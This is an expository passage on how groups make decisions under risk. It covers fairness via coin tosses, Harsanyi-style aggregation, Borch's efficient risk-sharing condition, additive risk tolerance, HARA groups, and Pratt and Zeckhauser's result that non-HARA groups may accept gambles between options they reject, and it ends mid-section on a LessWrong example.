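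The economist Mark Machina discussed a similar case in 1989, in which a mother has one present and two children and would rather draw lots than choose between them. She does not have to draw again when one child loses, because that child has already had an equal chance. Machina answers the charge of inconsistency by arguing that people who violate independence should not evaluate each new decision as if the earlier risks had never existed.

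Epstein and Segal turn this answer into a rule for groups. Once part of the risk has resolved, the group should rank the remaining options as it originally ranked the complete plans containing them, including the branch that did not happen. Under the product rule, after a fair coin toss, this amounts to adding each person's utility to what they would have had if the coin had landed the other way, then multiplying these sums together.

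In the concert example, the first friend has won the toss but would have had 0 if it had gone the other way, and the second has lost but would have had 1. If the group hands over the ticket, the two totals are 1 + 0 and 0 + 1, with a product of 1. If it tosses again, they are 0.5 + 0 and 0.5 + 1, with a product of 0.75, so the group hands over the ticket.

Epstein and Segal give a less obvious case, in which two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and two units are worth 3. The best plan under the product rule is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected utility of 5 + 2 = 7.

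| Plan for the money | Expected utilities before the toss | Product before the toss | Utilities after the toss | Product after the toss, ignoring the past | Product after the toss, counting the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit each | 7 and 7 | 49 | 12 and 2 | 24 | 14 × 14 = 196 |
| Both units to the loser | 6.5 and 6.5 | 42.25 | 10 and 3 | 30 | 12 × 15 = 180 |

A group that ignores the past will abandon its plan and give both units of money to the loser, although that policy is worse for both people when judged before the toss. The group will keep to its plan if it takes the past into account. Its updated rule is still quadratic, so it satisfies the same conditions at every stage.

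This seems to answer the charge of inconsistency adequately. But it makes the group a different kind of decision-maker from the individual in expected utility theory, who ranks the outcomes that are still possible without regard to what might have happened. To predict what a coin-tossing group will do next, we need to know which chances its members have already had.

### What survives without expected utility?

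McCarthy and colleagues had shown in 2019 that a form of Harsanyi's theorem survives without completeness or continuity. In their 2020 paper, McCarthy and colleagues drop independence too, for the members as well as the group. They assume instead that a single ranking of individual prospects applies to everyone and allows comparisons between people. They then impose three conditions on the group:

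- If every member has exactly the same prospect under two lotteries, the group is indifferent between them.
- When a lottery is certain to give all members the same result as each other, the group ranks it as the individual ranking does.
- If members swap places in one branch of a lottery, the lottery remains exactly as good.

Under Fixed, the first friend gets the ticket whether a coin lands heads or tails. Swapping the friends' places on tails gives Toss, which must be exactly as good as Fixed. Toss and Shared fate are also equally good, because each friend has the same prospect under both. And because Shared fate always gives both friends the same outcome, the group must rank it as an individual would rank an even chance of a ticket.

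The general proof has the same steps and shows that the group ranks every lottery as someone with an equal chance of being each member would. Harsanyi asked us to imagine such an observer in 1953, but here the observer's ranking follows from the three conditions. The result rules out both kinds of egalitarianism about risk. An ex ante egalitarian must reject the condition about swapping places, and an ex post egalitarian must reject the condition about identical prospects.

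However, the weighted sum no longer holds. In one example, the individual ranking is cautious in a way that violates independence. It values a prospect by multiplying each step up in utility by the square of the probability of reaching it. An even chance of 4 or 0 is then worth ¼ × 4 = 1. The table applies this rule to a group of four people, two of whom have the same utility whichever option the group chooses.

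| Utilities of the first two people | Value if the other two have 1 each | Value if the other two have 0 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 and 0 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

The group prefers equality between the first two people if the other two have 1, but not if they have 0. In a weighted sum, the other two people's terms would cancel, so they could not affect the choice. This apparent concern for equality comes entirely from how individuals are assumed to evaluate risk.

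Dropping independence for individuals also conflicts with the Pareto principle. Suppose two people each have 1 for certain, and the first can exchange theirs for an even chance of 4.1 or 0. The gamble is worth 1.025 to the first person and does not affect the second. But if the exchange goes ahead, an observer equally likely to be either person has a quarter chance of 0, a half chance of 1 and a quarter chance of 4.1. This is worth 0.76 to the observer, less than the certain 1 without the exchange, so the group opposes the exchange and violates strong Pareto. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, under their three conditions, each form of independence they consider is essentially equivalent to a corresponding Pareto condition.

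Independence also follows if we require the group to respect stochastic dominance, which means preferring a lottery that gives a better chance of outcomes the group ranks highly. For a group of two, the cautious rule values an outcome at three quarters of the lower utility plus one quarter of the higher, so (−1, 3) and (−2, 6) are both worth 0. But a coin toss between them is worth −0.25, so the group would rather give each person −0.125 for certain, even though it ranks that outcome below both possible results of the toss.

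Assuming completeness and a continuity condition, McCarthy and colleagues prove that groups of every size avoid such choices only if the individual ranking satisfies expected utility theory. The group then maximises the sum of its members' expected utilities, as Harsanyi concluded.

A group that tosses Diamond's coin violates dominance too. If the winner gets a utility of 2 and the loser gets 1, the toss is worth 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 under the product rule. The group therefore prefers the toss to a sure outcome worth 2.1, even though either result of the toss is worth only 2.

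## When does a group that shares money risks have one utility function?

The groups so far have ranked complete outcomes, which specify what happens to each member. The siblings who own a farm have a simpler problem, because they divide an uncertain income and each cares only about their own share. When will they choose among risky incomes by looking only at the total, as one person would?

In *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), Robert Wilson called a group a syndicate if its members make a common decision under uncertainty and share the resulting payoff. He had already solved a special case in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967), in which the group acts like an individual whose attitude to risk combines those of its members. To see how general this result is, we assume that the members are risk-averse, agree on the probabilities and cannot influence the outcome. We also assume that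 they can divide the money however they like, even if one member has to pay another.

### Efficient risk sharing

Suppose the farm earns $100,000 in a bad year and $300,000 in a good one, and the two are equally likely. Both siblings have logarithmic utility, so a sibling with twice as much money values an extra dollar half as much. The brother takes a fixed $50,000 and the sister gets the rest, which is $50,000 in a bad year and $250,000 in a good one.

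They can both do better if the brother gives his sister $1 in a bad year in return for $2 in a good one. He always has $50,000, so a dollar is worth the same to him in either year and he gains from the trade. In a good year she has five times as much as in a bad one, so the $2 she gives up is worth only 40% as much to her as the $1 she receives.

Trades like this are possible whenever the ratio between the siblings' marginal utilities differs from one state to another, where a state is one way the risk can turn out. Efficient risk sharing means dividing an uncertain total so that no other division would raise one member's expected utility without lowering another's. In an efficient division, there are positive weights a₁, …, aₙ such that in every state

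a₁u₁′(x₁) = a₂u₂′(x₂) = … = aₙuₙ′(xₙ),

where xᵢ is the amount member i receives. This is known as Borch's condition, after the economist Karl Borch.

To derive it, we can consider every list of expected utilities the members could get by dividing a given risk. If we average two divisions state by state, each risk-averse member gets at least the average of their two expected utilities. The set of attainable lists therefore has a boundary that bulges outwards, so a flat surface can touch it at any efficient point. As in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, the slope of that surface gives each member a weight, and the efficient division maximises the weighted sum of expected utilities.

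This sum is the average, over all states, of the weighted sum of utilities in each state, so we can maximise it one state at a time. In each state, the best division is one where an extra dollar adds the same weighted utility whoever receives it, because otherwise moving a dollar from one member to another would raise the sum.

For the siblings, the condition is a₁/x₁ = a₂/x₂, so each should get a fixed fraction of the income. If the brother takes a third, his share is worth as much to him as $57,700 for certain, up from $50,000. His sister's share is worth as much to her as $115,500 for certain, up from $111,800.

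Under this condition, each member's share depends only on the total. If hail ruins the sister's field but a bumper crop on the brother's makes up the loss, neither share changes. The shares also rise and fall together. If the total goes up, somebody gets more and their marginal utility falls. The others' marginal utility must then fall as well, so they get more too. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (Ogaku, 2025) recounts Borch's result that every efficient treaty between insurers amounts to pooling their risks and dividing the total loss.

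Efficiency does not determine the weights. The siblings would also share risk efficiently if the brother got 1% of the income every year. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, concluded that insurers who trade at given prices will not in general reach an efficient division, so they have to negotiate one. Aase (2008), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Syndicate*, describes a market with no restrictions on contracts, where competition does determine the weights. Each member's final share must then have the same market value as the risks they brought. Ogaku instead proposes a procedure in which members take turns posting prices for the possible divisions and the last member chooses one.

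### The group utility of money

Once the weights are fixed, we can define the group utility of money. For each total x, let U(x) be the highest value that

a₁u₁(x₁) + … + aₙuₙ(xₙ)

can take when the shares add up to x. Write fᵢ(x) for the amount that member i receives in this best division. The functions f₁, …, fₙ are the sharing rule.

Now suppose the total is uncertain, and call it X. Hara, Huang and Kuzmics (2007), in *Representative consumer's risk aversion and efficient risk-sharing rules*, set out the step that turns the group into an individual:

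a₁E[u₁(f₁(X))] + … + aₙE[uₙ(fₙ(X))] = E[a₁u₁(f₁(X)) + … + aₙuₙ(fₙ(X))] = E[U(X)].

The left side is the weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, which the group wants to maximise. The right side is the expected value of a single function, U, of the group's total income. A group with fixed weights that shares efficiently therefore ranks risky incomes exactly as a person with utility function U would.

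If the siblings always divide each total in the best way, they have only one division to consider for each total, so the total is all they need to know. Harsanyi's theorem alone does not establish this, because a weighted sum of utilities can depend on who gets what.

The first equality requires everyone to use the same probabilities, because otherwise we could not combine the separate expectations into one. Wilson also studied the harder case where members disagree about probabilities. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) later corrected his main result for that case in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*.

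### Why risk tolerances add up

The group's attitude to risk is related in a simple way to its members' attitudes. Risk tolerance is the reciprocal of absolute risk aversion, or −u′/u″, measured in dollars. A small risk costs a person roughly its variance divided by twice their risk tolerance. As a rule of thumb, a person's risk tolerance is about the amount r for which they would be indifferent between taking and refusing a bet with equal chances of winning r and losing r/2 (Smith 2004, *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*).

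An extra dollar for the group adds the same weighted utility whichever member gets it, so for every member i

U′(x) = aᵢuᵢ′(fᵢ(x)).

If we differentiate both sides, we get

U″(x) = aᵢuᵢ″(fᵢ(x)) · fᵢ′(x).

Write t(x) for the group's tolerance and tᵢ for member i's tolerance at the amount they receive. Dividing the first equation by the second and changing the sign gives t = tᵢ/fᵢ′, or

fᵢ′(x) = tᵢ/t.

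Here fᵢ′(x) is the part of an extra dollar that goes to member i. These parts must add up to one dollar, so

t = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ.

Wilson showed that the group's risk tolerance is the sum of its members' tolerances, and that each member's share of an extra dollar is their tolerance divided by that sum. A more tolerant member bears more of the risk but doesn't necessarily get more of the money, because side payments can compensate the others.

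We can now return to the square-root person and the risk-neutral partner, who had to choose between $400 for certain and an even chance of $1,000. A risk-neutral person has infinite tolerance, so the pair does too, and it should gamble. Suppose they would otherwise have split the $400 equally. The risk-neutral partner can promise the other $225 whatever happens and keep the rest, which is worth $275 on average. Both are better off than with $200. (If the gamble fails, the partner has to pay the $225 out of pocket.)

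Large groups can be almost risk-neutral even if no member is. In Eliashberg and Winkler's *Risk Sharing and Group Decision Making* (1981), a group of n equally risk-averse members has one nth of each member's risk aversion, so the group's risk aversion shrinks towards zero as it grows. This applies to a risk of fixed size, because if the stakes double whenever the membership does, each member bears as much risk as before.

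Smith applies similar reasoning to companies. Suppose a shareholder with a risk tolerance of $100,000 holds $10,000 of stock in a company worth $10 billion. This person bears one millionth of any gain or loss, and so would like the company to act as if its risk tolerance were $100 billion. But in interviews, top executives typically give answers that imply a tolerance of about a sixth of the book value of the company's equity. Smith suggests that these figures are so low because managers have most of their own wealth tied up in the firm.

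### Two partners who would both refuse a bet

Suppose two business partners have exponential utility functions, −e^(−x/t), where t is the partner's risk tolerance and doesn't change with wealth. If we measure money in thousands of dollars, the first partner's risk tolerance is 1 and the second's is 3. Someone offers them a bet with equal chances of winning 3 and losing 1.5.

We can value the bet by its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that would be exactly as good. For a person with tolerance t, this is

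−t · ln(½e^(−3/t) + ½e^(1.5/t)).

It comes to −0.82 for the first partner and −0.02 for the second, so each would refuse the bet alone. The second only just refuses, as we would expect from Smith's rule of thumb.

Borch's condition tells us how they should share it. The partners' marginal utilities are e^(−x₁) and ⅓e^(−x₂/3). If we set the weighted marginal utilities equal, take logarithms and use the fact that x₁ + x₂ = x, we get

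x₁ = x/4 + k and x₂ = 3x/4 − k, where k = ¾ ln(3a₁/a₂).

The first partner therefore takes a quarter of any gain or loss and the second takes three quarters, in proportion to their risk tolerances. The weights affect only k, a fixed payment from the second partner to the first. If the second partner's weight is three times the first's, k is zero. Eliashberg and Winkler obtain the same kind of rule for any two members with exponential utility.

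| Arrangement | First partner's certainty equivalent | Second partner's certainty equivalent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takes the whole bet | −0.82 | 0 | −0.82 |
| Second takes the whole bet | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| They split it equally | −0.16 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| They split it 1 to 3 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Both partners gain from the efficient split. The first either wins 0.75 or loses 0.375, and the second either wins 2.25 or loses 1.125. An equal split leaves the first partner with too much risk. The second could pay the first compensation, but then there would be almost nothing left to gain.

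We find the group's utility of money by putting these shares back into the weighted sum. With weights 1 and 3, the sum is −e^(−x/4) − 3e^(−x/4) = −4e^(−x/4), an exponential function with tolerance 4. A person with tolerance 4 would have a certainty equivalent of 0.15 for the bet, the same as the total in the last row. The pair accepts the bet, as that person would, although each member would turn it down alone.

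Other weights change the 4 in front of the exponential to another positive number, which doesn't affect the pair's choices. The partners can accept the bet before they finish bargaining over how to split the 0.15.

### When do the weights not matter?

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, ask whether three oil companies considering a joint lease must agree how to divide the costs and revenues before deciding whether to buy it. In general they must, because the group's risk tolerance is the sum of the members' risk tolerances at the amounts they receive, and those amounts depend on the weights on the members' utilities.

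Suppose one of two partners has logarithmic utility and the other has exponential utility with tolerance 1. The first partner's tolerance equals that partner's wealth, so the pair's tolerance is the first partner's wealth plus 1. If the pair has 10 in total and the first partner holds 9 of it, the pair's tolerance is 10. If the first partner holds only 2, the pair's tolerance is 3. A bet with equal chances of winning 1.2 and losing 1 has an average gain of 0.1. By the variance formula, its risk costs the pair about 0.06 in the first case and about 0.20 in the second. The pair should therefore accept the bet in the first case and refuse it in the second, although their total wealth and tastes are the same in both.

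The weights stop mattering if every member's tolerance is a straight line with the same slope. Let member i's tolerance at wealth xᵢ be cᵢ + s·xᵢ, where the constants cᵢ may differ but s is the same for everyone. Adding these up gives

t(x) = (c₁ + … + cₙ) + s·x,

because the xᵢ add up to x. The division has dropped out. Tolerance at every level of wealth determines a utility function up to its zero point and unit, so U represents the same preferences whatever the weights.

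No other case works at all levels of wealth. Any division of a given total is efficient if we set each member's weight to the reciprocal of their marginal utility. So if the group's risk tolerance does not depend on the weights, moving a little money from one member to another must leave it unchanged. The first member's tolerance must then fall by as much as the second's rises, which means that tolerance changes with wealth at the same rate for both. Each rate depends only on that member's own wealth, so the two can be equal at all levels of wealth only if both are constant.

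Utility functions whose tolerance is a straight line are called HARA functions, short for hyperbolic absolute risk aversion. Pratt and Zeckhauser call a group a HARA group if all its members have such functions with the same slope, which they take to be zero or positive. The slope determines the shape of the function:

| Slope of tolerance | Utility function | Efficient division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exponential | Risk in proportion to tolerances; weights set the side payments |
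| 1 | Logarithmic, ln(x − m) | Each member gets their own m, then a fixed fraction of the rest |
| Any other positive number s | Power, with exponent 1 − 1/s, such as √(x − m) for s = 2 | As for logarithmic utility |

The number m is a base level of wealth, which may differ between members. If the sister's utility is ln x and the brother's is ln(x − 20), the brother gets the first 20 and they split the rest in fixed fractions. The weights determine the fractions, but the pair's utility is ln(x − 20) for any weights.

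Some HARA groups are no bolder than their members. Suppose both siblings have utility √x and no other money. With equal weights they split every total equally, and the group utility of money is √2 · √x. With weights of 2 and 1 they split it 80 to 20, and the group utility is √5 · √x. In both cases the pair values an even chance of $1,000 or nothing at $250, as one sibling would alone. Each sibling's tolerance is twice the amount they hold, so the pair's tolerance is twice the total however they divide it. Combining tolerances made the exponential partners bolder because each partner's tolerance stayed the same when they took a smaller share.

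### What a HARA group can do

Pratt and Zeckhauser, who credit Wilson with noting these results, list four properties of a HARA group whose initial wealth is certain:

- Efficient members share every risk in the same constant proportions, after fixed side payments.
- For any two risks, the members can agree which is better without first settling how to share it.
- The group's choices agree with a single utility function, whose tolerance is the sum of the members' constants plus the common slope times total wealth.
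- The members lose nothing by sharing several risks separately, even if the risks are correlated.

The second property is that a HARA group's Pareto frontiers for two different risks never cross. The Pareto frontier for a risk is the set of combinations of expected utilities that the members can reach by sharing it efficiently. The exponential partners' certainty equivalents add up to 0.15 if they take the bet, and to zero if they refuse it and only pass money between them. So for any arrangement without the bet, there is a way of sharing the bet that both prefer.

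The fourth property follows from the constant proportions, because a quarter of one gain plus a quarter of another is a quarter of the sum. When several people own a portfolio of stocks under a curved sharing rule, one person's efficient share of the gain on one stock may depend on how the other stocks have done, so the owners cannot divide each gain separately.

When the proportions are constant, the members also agree on what the group should do. After sharing, member i's utility as a function of the group's total is uᵢ(fᵢ(x)). Its slope is uᵢ′(fᵢ(x)) · fᵢ′(x), which equals U′(x) · fᵢ′(x)/aᵢ. If fᵢ′ is constant, this is U′(x) times a positive number, so the member ranks risky totals exactly as the group does. *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society* (Aase, 2022) explains that such a group can let any member decide for everyone. For example, the cautious partner with a quarter of the bet wants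 to accept it as much as the bolder partner with three quarters does.

Smith's example of a firm with three shareholders shows how much their agreement on the firm's risk tolerance depends on their shares. The shareholders' personal risk tolerances are $2 million, $3.33 million and $3 million. If each owns a third of the firm, they want it to act with tolerances of $6 million, $10 million and $9 million respectively. If they own 24%, 40% and 36%, in proportion to their personal tolerances, they all want $8.33 million, the sum of those tolerances.

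But the first of these shareholders has exponential utility and the other two have power functions with different exponents, so they are not a HARA group and their agreement is exact only for very small risks. If they own equal shares, their valuations of an even chance of $5 million or nothing range from $1.994 million to $2.202 million. If they first trade shares in a competitive market, the range narrows to $2.146 million to $2.148 million. A group can therefore nearly agree on the value of a moderate risk without meeting the exact condition.

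### How restrictive is the condition?

Members usually also face risks that the group does not share, such as losing a job. Pratt and Zeckhauser give three reasons why groups don't share them: members may disagree about the probabilities, they may be able to influence their own outcomes, or the others may be unable to check what happened. The group's decisions then depend on each member's derived utility, which is their utility from the shared money, averaged over their private risks.

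For exponential members this changes nothing, provided the private risks are independent of the shared one. If W is the member's uncertain private wealth, then

E[−e^(−(W + x)/t)] = −E[e^(−W/t)] · e^(−x/t),

which is the original function of x times a positive number. Other HARA functions generally lose their straight-line tolerance. Suppose someone with logarithmic utility has an even chance of a private wealth of 10 or 30. Their tolerance for an independent shared risk is 12 if they receive nothing from the group, 24 if they receive 10, and about 35.3 if they receive 20. The last increase is smaller than the one before, so this is not a straight line. If the members can pool their private risks as well, and agree on the probabilities, the original functions apply again and all four properties return.

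Requiring a common slope is also demanding. Hara and colleagues cite survey estimates of relative risk aversion, which is absolute risk aversion multiplied by wealth. The median was around 7, but 5% of people were at 33 or higher and another 5% at 1.3 or lower. If each person's relative risk aversion is constant, as the survey assumed, the slope of their risk tolerance is 1 divided by their relative risk aversion. The three figures then give slopes of about 0.14, 0.03 and 0.77, so two people picked at random are unlikely to form a HARA group.

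Two such people can still behave as one individual if they fix their weights in advance and keep to them. Pratt and Zeckhauser show that a pair that leaves its weights open may accept a gamble between two options even though it would reject either option by itself.

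## Why might a group accept a gamble between options it would reject?

A couple is planning a holiday, and neither will go anywhere without the other's consent. One of them loves swimming and the other loves hiking. Their utilities are as follows:

| Option | Swimmer | Hiker |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Go to the sea | 1 | 0 |
| Go to the mountains | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin between the sea and the mountains | 0.5 | 0.5 |

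The hiker vetoes the sea and the swimmer vetoes the mountains, so the couple would turn down either trip by itself. But both prefer the coin toss to staying at home, so they accept it.

A person who satisfies the vNM axioms never accepts a gamble between options they would reject. Suppose such a person prefers home to both the mountains and the sea. Because they prefer home to the mountains, independence implies that they prefer an even chance of home or the sea to an even chance of the mountains or the sea. Because they prefer home to the sea, independence also implies that they prefer home for certain to an even chance of home or the sea. By transitivity, they prefer home for certain to an even chance of the mountains or the sea.

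The group that tossed Diamond's coin cared about fairness, but the couple need not, because each of them only compares the toss with staying at home. Their agreement must be binding, because once the coin lands on the sea, the hiker would rather stay at home and would veto the trip if still able to.

Pratt and Zeckhauser give a similar example, in which one spouse wants to play tennis in the Bahamas and the other wants to shop in Paris. Each would rather stay at home than spend any length of time in the other's favourite place, so a shorter trip doesn't help. Money might help, because the tennis player could pay the shopper to come along. But Pratt and Zeckhauser proved that the problem usually remains even in groups that only divide money and can make any side payments they like.

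### Two rejected options and an accepted coin toss

Suppose the members of a group are risk-averse, agree on the probabilities and keep what they have unless everyone consents to a change. Pratt and Zeckhauser call a risk unacceptable if, however the members divided it, at least one of them would rather keep their present wealth. A group is a HARA group if its members' risk tolerances are all straight lines in wealth with the same slope. Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that for any other group, at almost every starting position, there are unacceptable risks that become acceptable when the group randomises between them. They call this a Horror, for "Happily Okays Randomized Risks Over Rejects".

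We can construct a case with two business partners, measuring money in thousands of dollars. The logarithmic partner has utility ln w and holds 10.1. The exponential partner has utility −10^(−w) and holds 1.3. (Using 10 instead of e makes the arithmetic easier. This partner's risk tolerance is about 0.43 at any level of wealth.) Together they have 11.4, and they consider two options:

- The loss: they give up 0.2 for certain, which leaves 11.2.
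- The venture: they end up with either 2 or 103 in total, with equal probability.

They reject the loss, because any division of 11.2 leaves at least one of them with less than before. We can show that they reject the venture too by using Borch's condition for efficient risk sharing, which requires the ratio of the partners' marginal utilities to be the same whether the venture succeeds or fails. Their marginal utilities are proportional to 1/w₁ and 10^(−w₂), so w₁ × 10^(−w₂) must be the same in both cases. One division that meets this condition gives them 1 each if the venture fails, and gives the logarithmic partner 100 and the exponential partner 3 if it succeeds. The product is 0.1 either way.

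Under this division, the venture is worth a guaranteed 10 to the logarithmic partner and a guaranteed 1.297 to the exponential partner. Each amount is less than that partner holds now. Because the division is efficient, any other division that makes one partner better off makes the other worse off, so no division satisfies both.

Now suppose a fair coin decides between the loss and the venture, and the partners agree on these shares:

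| Result | Probability | Logarithmic partner | Exponential partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1/2 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| Venture fails | 1/4 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| Venture succeeds | 1/4 | 100.3 | 2.7 |
| Certain amount that is exactly as good as the whole gamble | | 10.15 | 1.315 |

Both partners now gain, so they accept a coin toss between a venture they would turn down and a certain loss.

### Why the coin helps

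As we saw in deriving Borch's condition, the utilities that members can attain by dividing a single risk form a convex set, so a coin toss between two divisions of the same risk never helps them. But the union of two such sets may not be convex, and randomising between the two risks can then give members combinations of expected utilities that they could not attain by dividing either risk alone.

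The notch appears where the Pareto frontiers of the two risks cross. The table shows what the venture is worth to the partners under three efficient divisions:

| Shares if the venture fails | Shares if it succeeds | Worth to logarithmic partner | Worth to exponential partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 99.2 and 3.8 | 7.04 | 1.80 | 8.84 |
| 1 and 1 | 100 and 3 | 10.00 | 1.30 | 11.30 |
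| 1.52 and 0.48 | 100.7 and 2.3 | 12.38 | 0.77 | 13.15 |

Their present wealth is worth 11.4 in total however they divide it, so the venture is worse than keeping that wealth under the divisions in the top two rows and better under the one in the bottom row. As we saw earlier, such a pair can bear more risk when the logarithmic partner is richer.

Pratt and Zeckhauser explain the crossing with what they call expansion paths. If we fix the weights on the members' utilities and vary the total, the efficient division traces one of these paths on a graph with one member's utility on each axis. For these partners, w₁ × 10^(−w₂) equals some constant k along each path. The exponential partner's utility is then −k/w₁, or −k·e^(−u₁), where u₁ is the logarithmic partner's utility, so the path is curved.

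The second division in the table lies on the path with k = 0.1. If the venture fails, the partners' utilities are 0 and −0.1, and if it succeeds they are 4.61 and −0.001. Their expected utilities are halfway between, at (2.30, −0.0505). This point is below the path, which passes through (2.30, −0.01), and lies instead on the path with k = 0.505.

When the partners share the venture in this way, giving the logarithmic partner slightly more utility lowers the exponential partner's utility by 0.23 units per unit gained. If they held the equivalent amounts, 10 and 1.297, for certain, it would fall by 1.16 units. The frontiers for the venture and for the certain amounts therefore have different slopes at the point they share, so they cross there.

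The exponential partner therefore loses little when the logarithmic partner is favoured in the venture, and gains a lot from being favoured when the total is certain. In the accepted gamble, the logarithmic partner's share of the venture is worth 10.74, more than the 10.1 they hold now, while the exponential partner's share after the loss is 1.6, more than 1.3. With a coin deciding between the two options, these gains are large enough to leave both partners better off overall, even with the loss of 0.2.

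If every path is a straight line, the midpoint stays on the same path, so the exchange rates match and the frontiers touch without crossing. Pratt and Zeckhauser show that only a HARA group has straight paths for all weights. In any other group, the paths are curved, except possibly at isolated weights.

Proving the theorem for a given starting position still requires a suitable risk. The paths can be thought of as filaments that run the length of a rope. If a filament inside the rope is not straight, every point on it lies on a straight line between two points of some other filament. The totals of money at those two points, with the right probabilities, form a risk whose frontier crosses the frontier for money received with certainty at the starting position. If both options are then made slightly worse, the group would reject each one but still accept the gamble between them.

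### The exceptions

*Efficient Risk Sharing* (Pratt, 2000) later simplified and completed this analysis. Its exceptions are the linear sharing rules that make all members rank risky totals the same way. A non-HARA group can have only one such rule, or a countable list of them if its members have certain periodic variants of HARA functions.

If two people have the same utility function, whatever its shape, and start with equal wealth, they can split everything equally and never need to gamble between options they would reject. Whenever a gamble between two options benefits both of them, at least one option has a sum of expected utilities above the present sum, and they can both gain by splitting that option equally. This generally doesn't hold if one of them starts richer.

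For exponential members, Bone (1998), in *Risk-sharing CARA individuals are collectively EU*, proved that a group's agreed choices conform to expected utility theory if the members share risk efficiently. ("CARA" stands for constant absolute risk aversion.)

### Fixed weights and vetoes

A group with fixed weights would not behave like the couple or the partners. If a coin toss between two options gives every member more expected utility than the status quo, it also has a higher weighted sum of utilities, for any positive weights. That sum is the average of the two options' sums, so at least one option must also beat the status quo, and the group would choose it without tossing a coin. The two examples are therefore consistent with the finding that any group with fixed weights and efficient sharing maximises the expected value of a single utility function of its total income.

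Suppose the couple gives the swimmer a weight of a and the hiker a weight of 1 − a. The sea then scores a, the mountains score 1 − a and home scores 0.4. Either the sea or the mountains scores at least 0.5, so the couple never stays at home.

The partners' present holdings are efficient if the logarithmic partner has a weight of 1 and the exponential partner a weight of 0.86. If we keep these weights and divide every total in the best way, the options score as follows:

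| Option | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Loss | 2.25 |
| Present wealth | 2.27 |
| Coin toss between loss and venture | 2.31 |
| Venture | 2.37 |

The coin toss scores halfway between the loss and the venture, as expected utility theory requires, and the pair takes the venture. But with these weights, they divide the venture as in the bottom row of the earlier table. The exponential partner's share is then worth 0.77, down from 1.3, and that partner would veto the venture if they could. To win their consent, the group would have to change the weights, which in this case would make the venture unattractive to the other partner.

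So a group resembles one individual only while the weights on its members stay fixed, whereas unanimous consent lets those weights shift from one option to the next. Smith adds that requiring all shareholders to approve a gamble leaves some pairs of gambles unranked, and therefore assumes that a firm can rank any two gambles. If the firm also follows expected utility theory, it needs fixed weights for its shareholders. Choosing those weights requires comparisons between people, which Smith thinks would be difficult in practice.

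A group might accept fixed weights in advance if it expects to make many decisions and believes that the gains and losses will roughly balance. Accepting them is harder when one decision matters far more than the others, as it does for the exponential partner, who could lose most of their wealth in the venture.

The theorem guarantees that troublesome gambles exist but does not measure how much they matter. In the example, the partners face totals as far apart as 2 and 103, yet the coin toss improves their positions by only about 0.5% and 1.2%. Pratt and Zeckhauser allow that such behaviour may rarely arise in practice. But Zeckhauser observes in *New Frontiers Beyond Risk and Uncertainty* that few group decisions allow side payments. Groups that cannot make them are more like the holiday couple, who gain a lot from the coin toss.

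### Taking two bad risks together

Tossing a coin between two unacceptable risks means taking only one of them. Could a group also want to take both? Suppose a person dislikes each of two independent risks but has to take one. If the person would always still dislike the other, Pratt and Zeckhauser call this proper risk aversion, which they consider desirable in an individual. It implies, for example, that insuring against one risk makes a person more willing to take on others.

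Pratt and Zeckhauser define a simple and a total version of properness for groups. A group is simply proper if two independent unacceptable risks never become acceptable together when the members must divide each risk separately. It is totally proper if this holds even when the members can divide the combined result however they like. A HARA group whose initial wealth is certain is totally proper, and taking both unacceptable risks is worse for it than taking either alone.

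Other groups are at least simply proper if all their members are proper. To prove this, suppose that the members divide two risks, x and y, separately, and that nobody objects to taking both. For each member i, let aᵢ be the certain payment that would make their share of x as good as nothing, and let bᵢ be the corresponding payment for y. A proper member would not gain from taking both shares along with both payments. Since the member accepts the two shares without the payments, aᵢ + bᵢ cannot be positive.

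The payments for x and the payments for y cannot both have positive totals across all members. If the payments for x add up to zero or less, the members could finance them among themselves, and everyone would accept x alone. The same argument applies to y, so at least one of the risks was already acceptable on its own.

Pratt and Zeckhauser conjectured that a group of proper members is also totally proper, and a computer-aided search found no counterexample. They also describe a complication when a group has to accept a bad risk. The members might share the risk equally, but one might also pay the other a large sum. The recipient may then be rich enough to want another risk that the group previously rejected. As with the coin toss, changing the division changes which risks the group will take.

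Fixing the weights removes this ambiguity, but the group's utility function may still not reflect its members' caution. Kimball's *Standard Risk Aversion* (1993) studies a stronger property than proper risk aversion. A person with standard risk aversion invests less in a risky asset when they also face an independent risk that makes an extra dollar more valuable on average.

Suen (2018), in *Standard Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk Sharing*, gives an example of a couple that invests more when it faces an additional risk, though neither partner would do so alone. One partner has exponential utility and would not change their investment. The other has power utility and would invest less. Together, with fixed weights, they have 4.5 to spend and can borrow to invest in an asset that gains 24% or loses 20% with equal probability. They invest 5.093 without the additional risk and 5.105 when they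 also face equal chances of losing 2, gaining nothing or gaining 2.6.

The increase is small, but an individual with standard risk aversion would never make it. Suen proves that a group has standard risk aversion, and hence proper risk aversion, if every member's risk tolerance rises with wealth and the square of that tolerance is a concave function of wealth. This condition is not necessary, because a group whose members all have logarithmic utility fails it, yet the group's utility is also logarithmic and therefore standard.

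### When the group maximises expected utility but its members do not

A group can also maximise expected utility when its members individually do not. The LessWrong forum post *agents which are eu maximizing as a group are not eu* describes two traders who pool their returns and want to maximise the expected logarithm of their total wealth. They choose trades separately but follow the same rule, and their results are independent.

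If X₁ and X₂ are the multiples by which the two traders' money grows, the group's score for a trade is

E[ln((X₁ + X₂)/2)].

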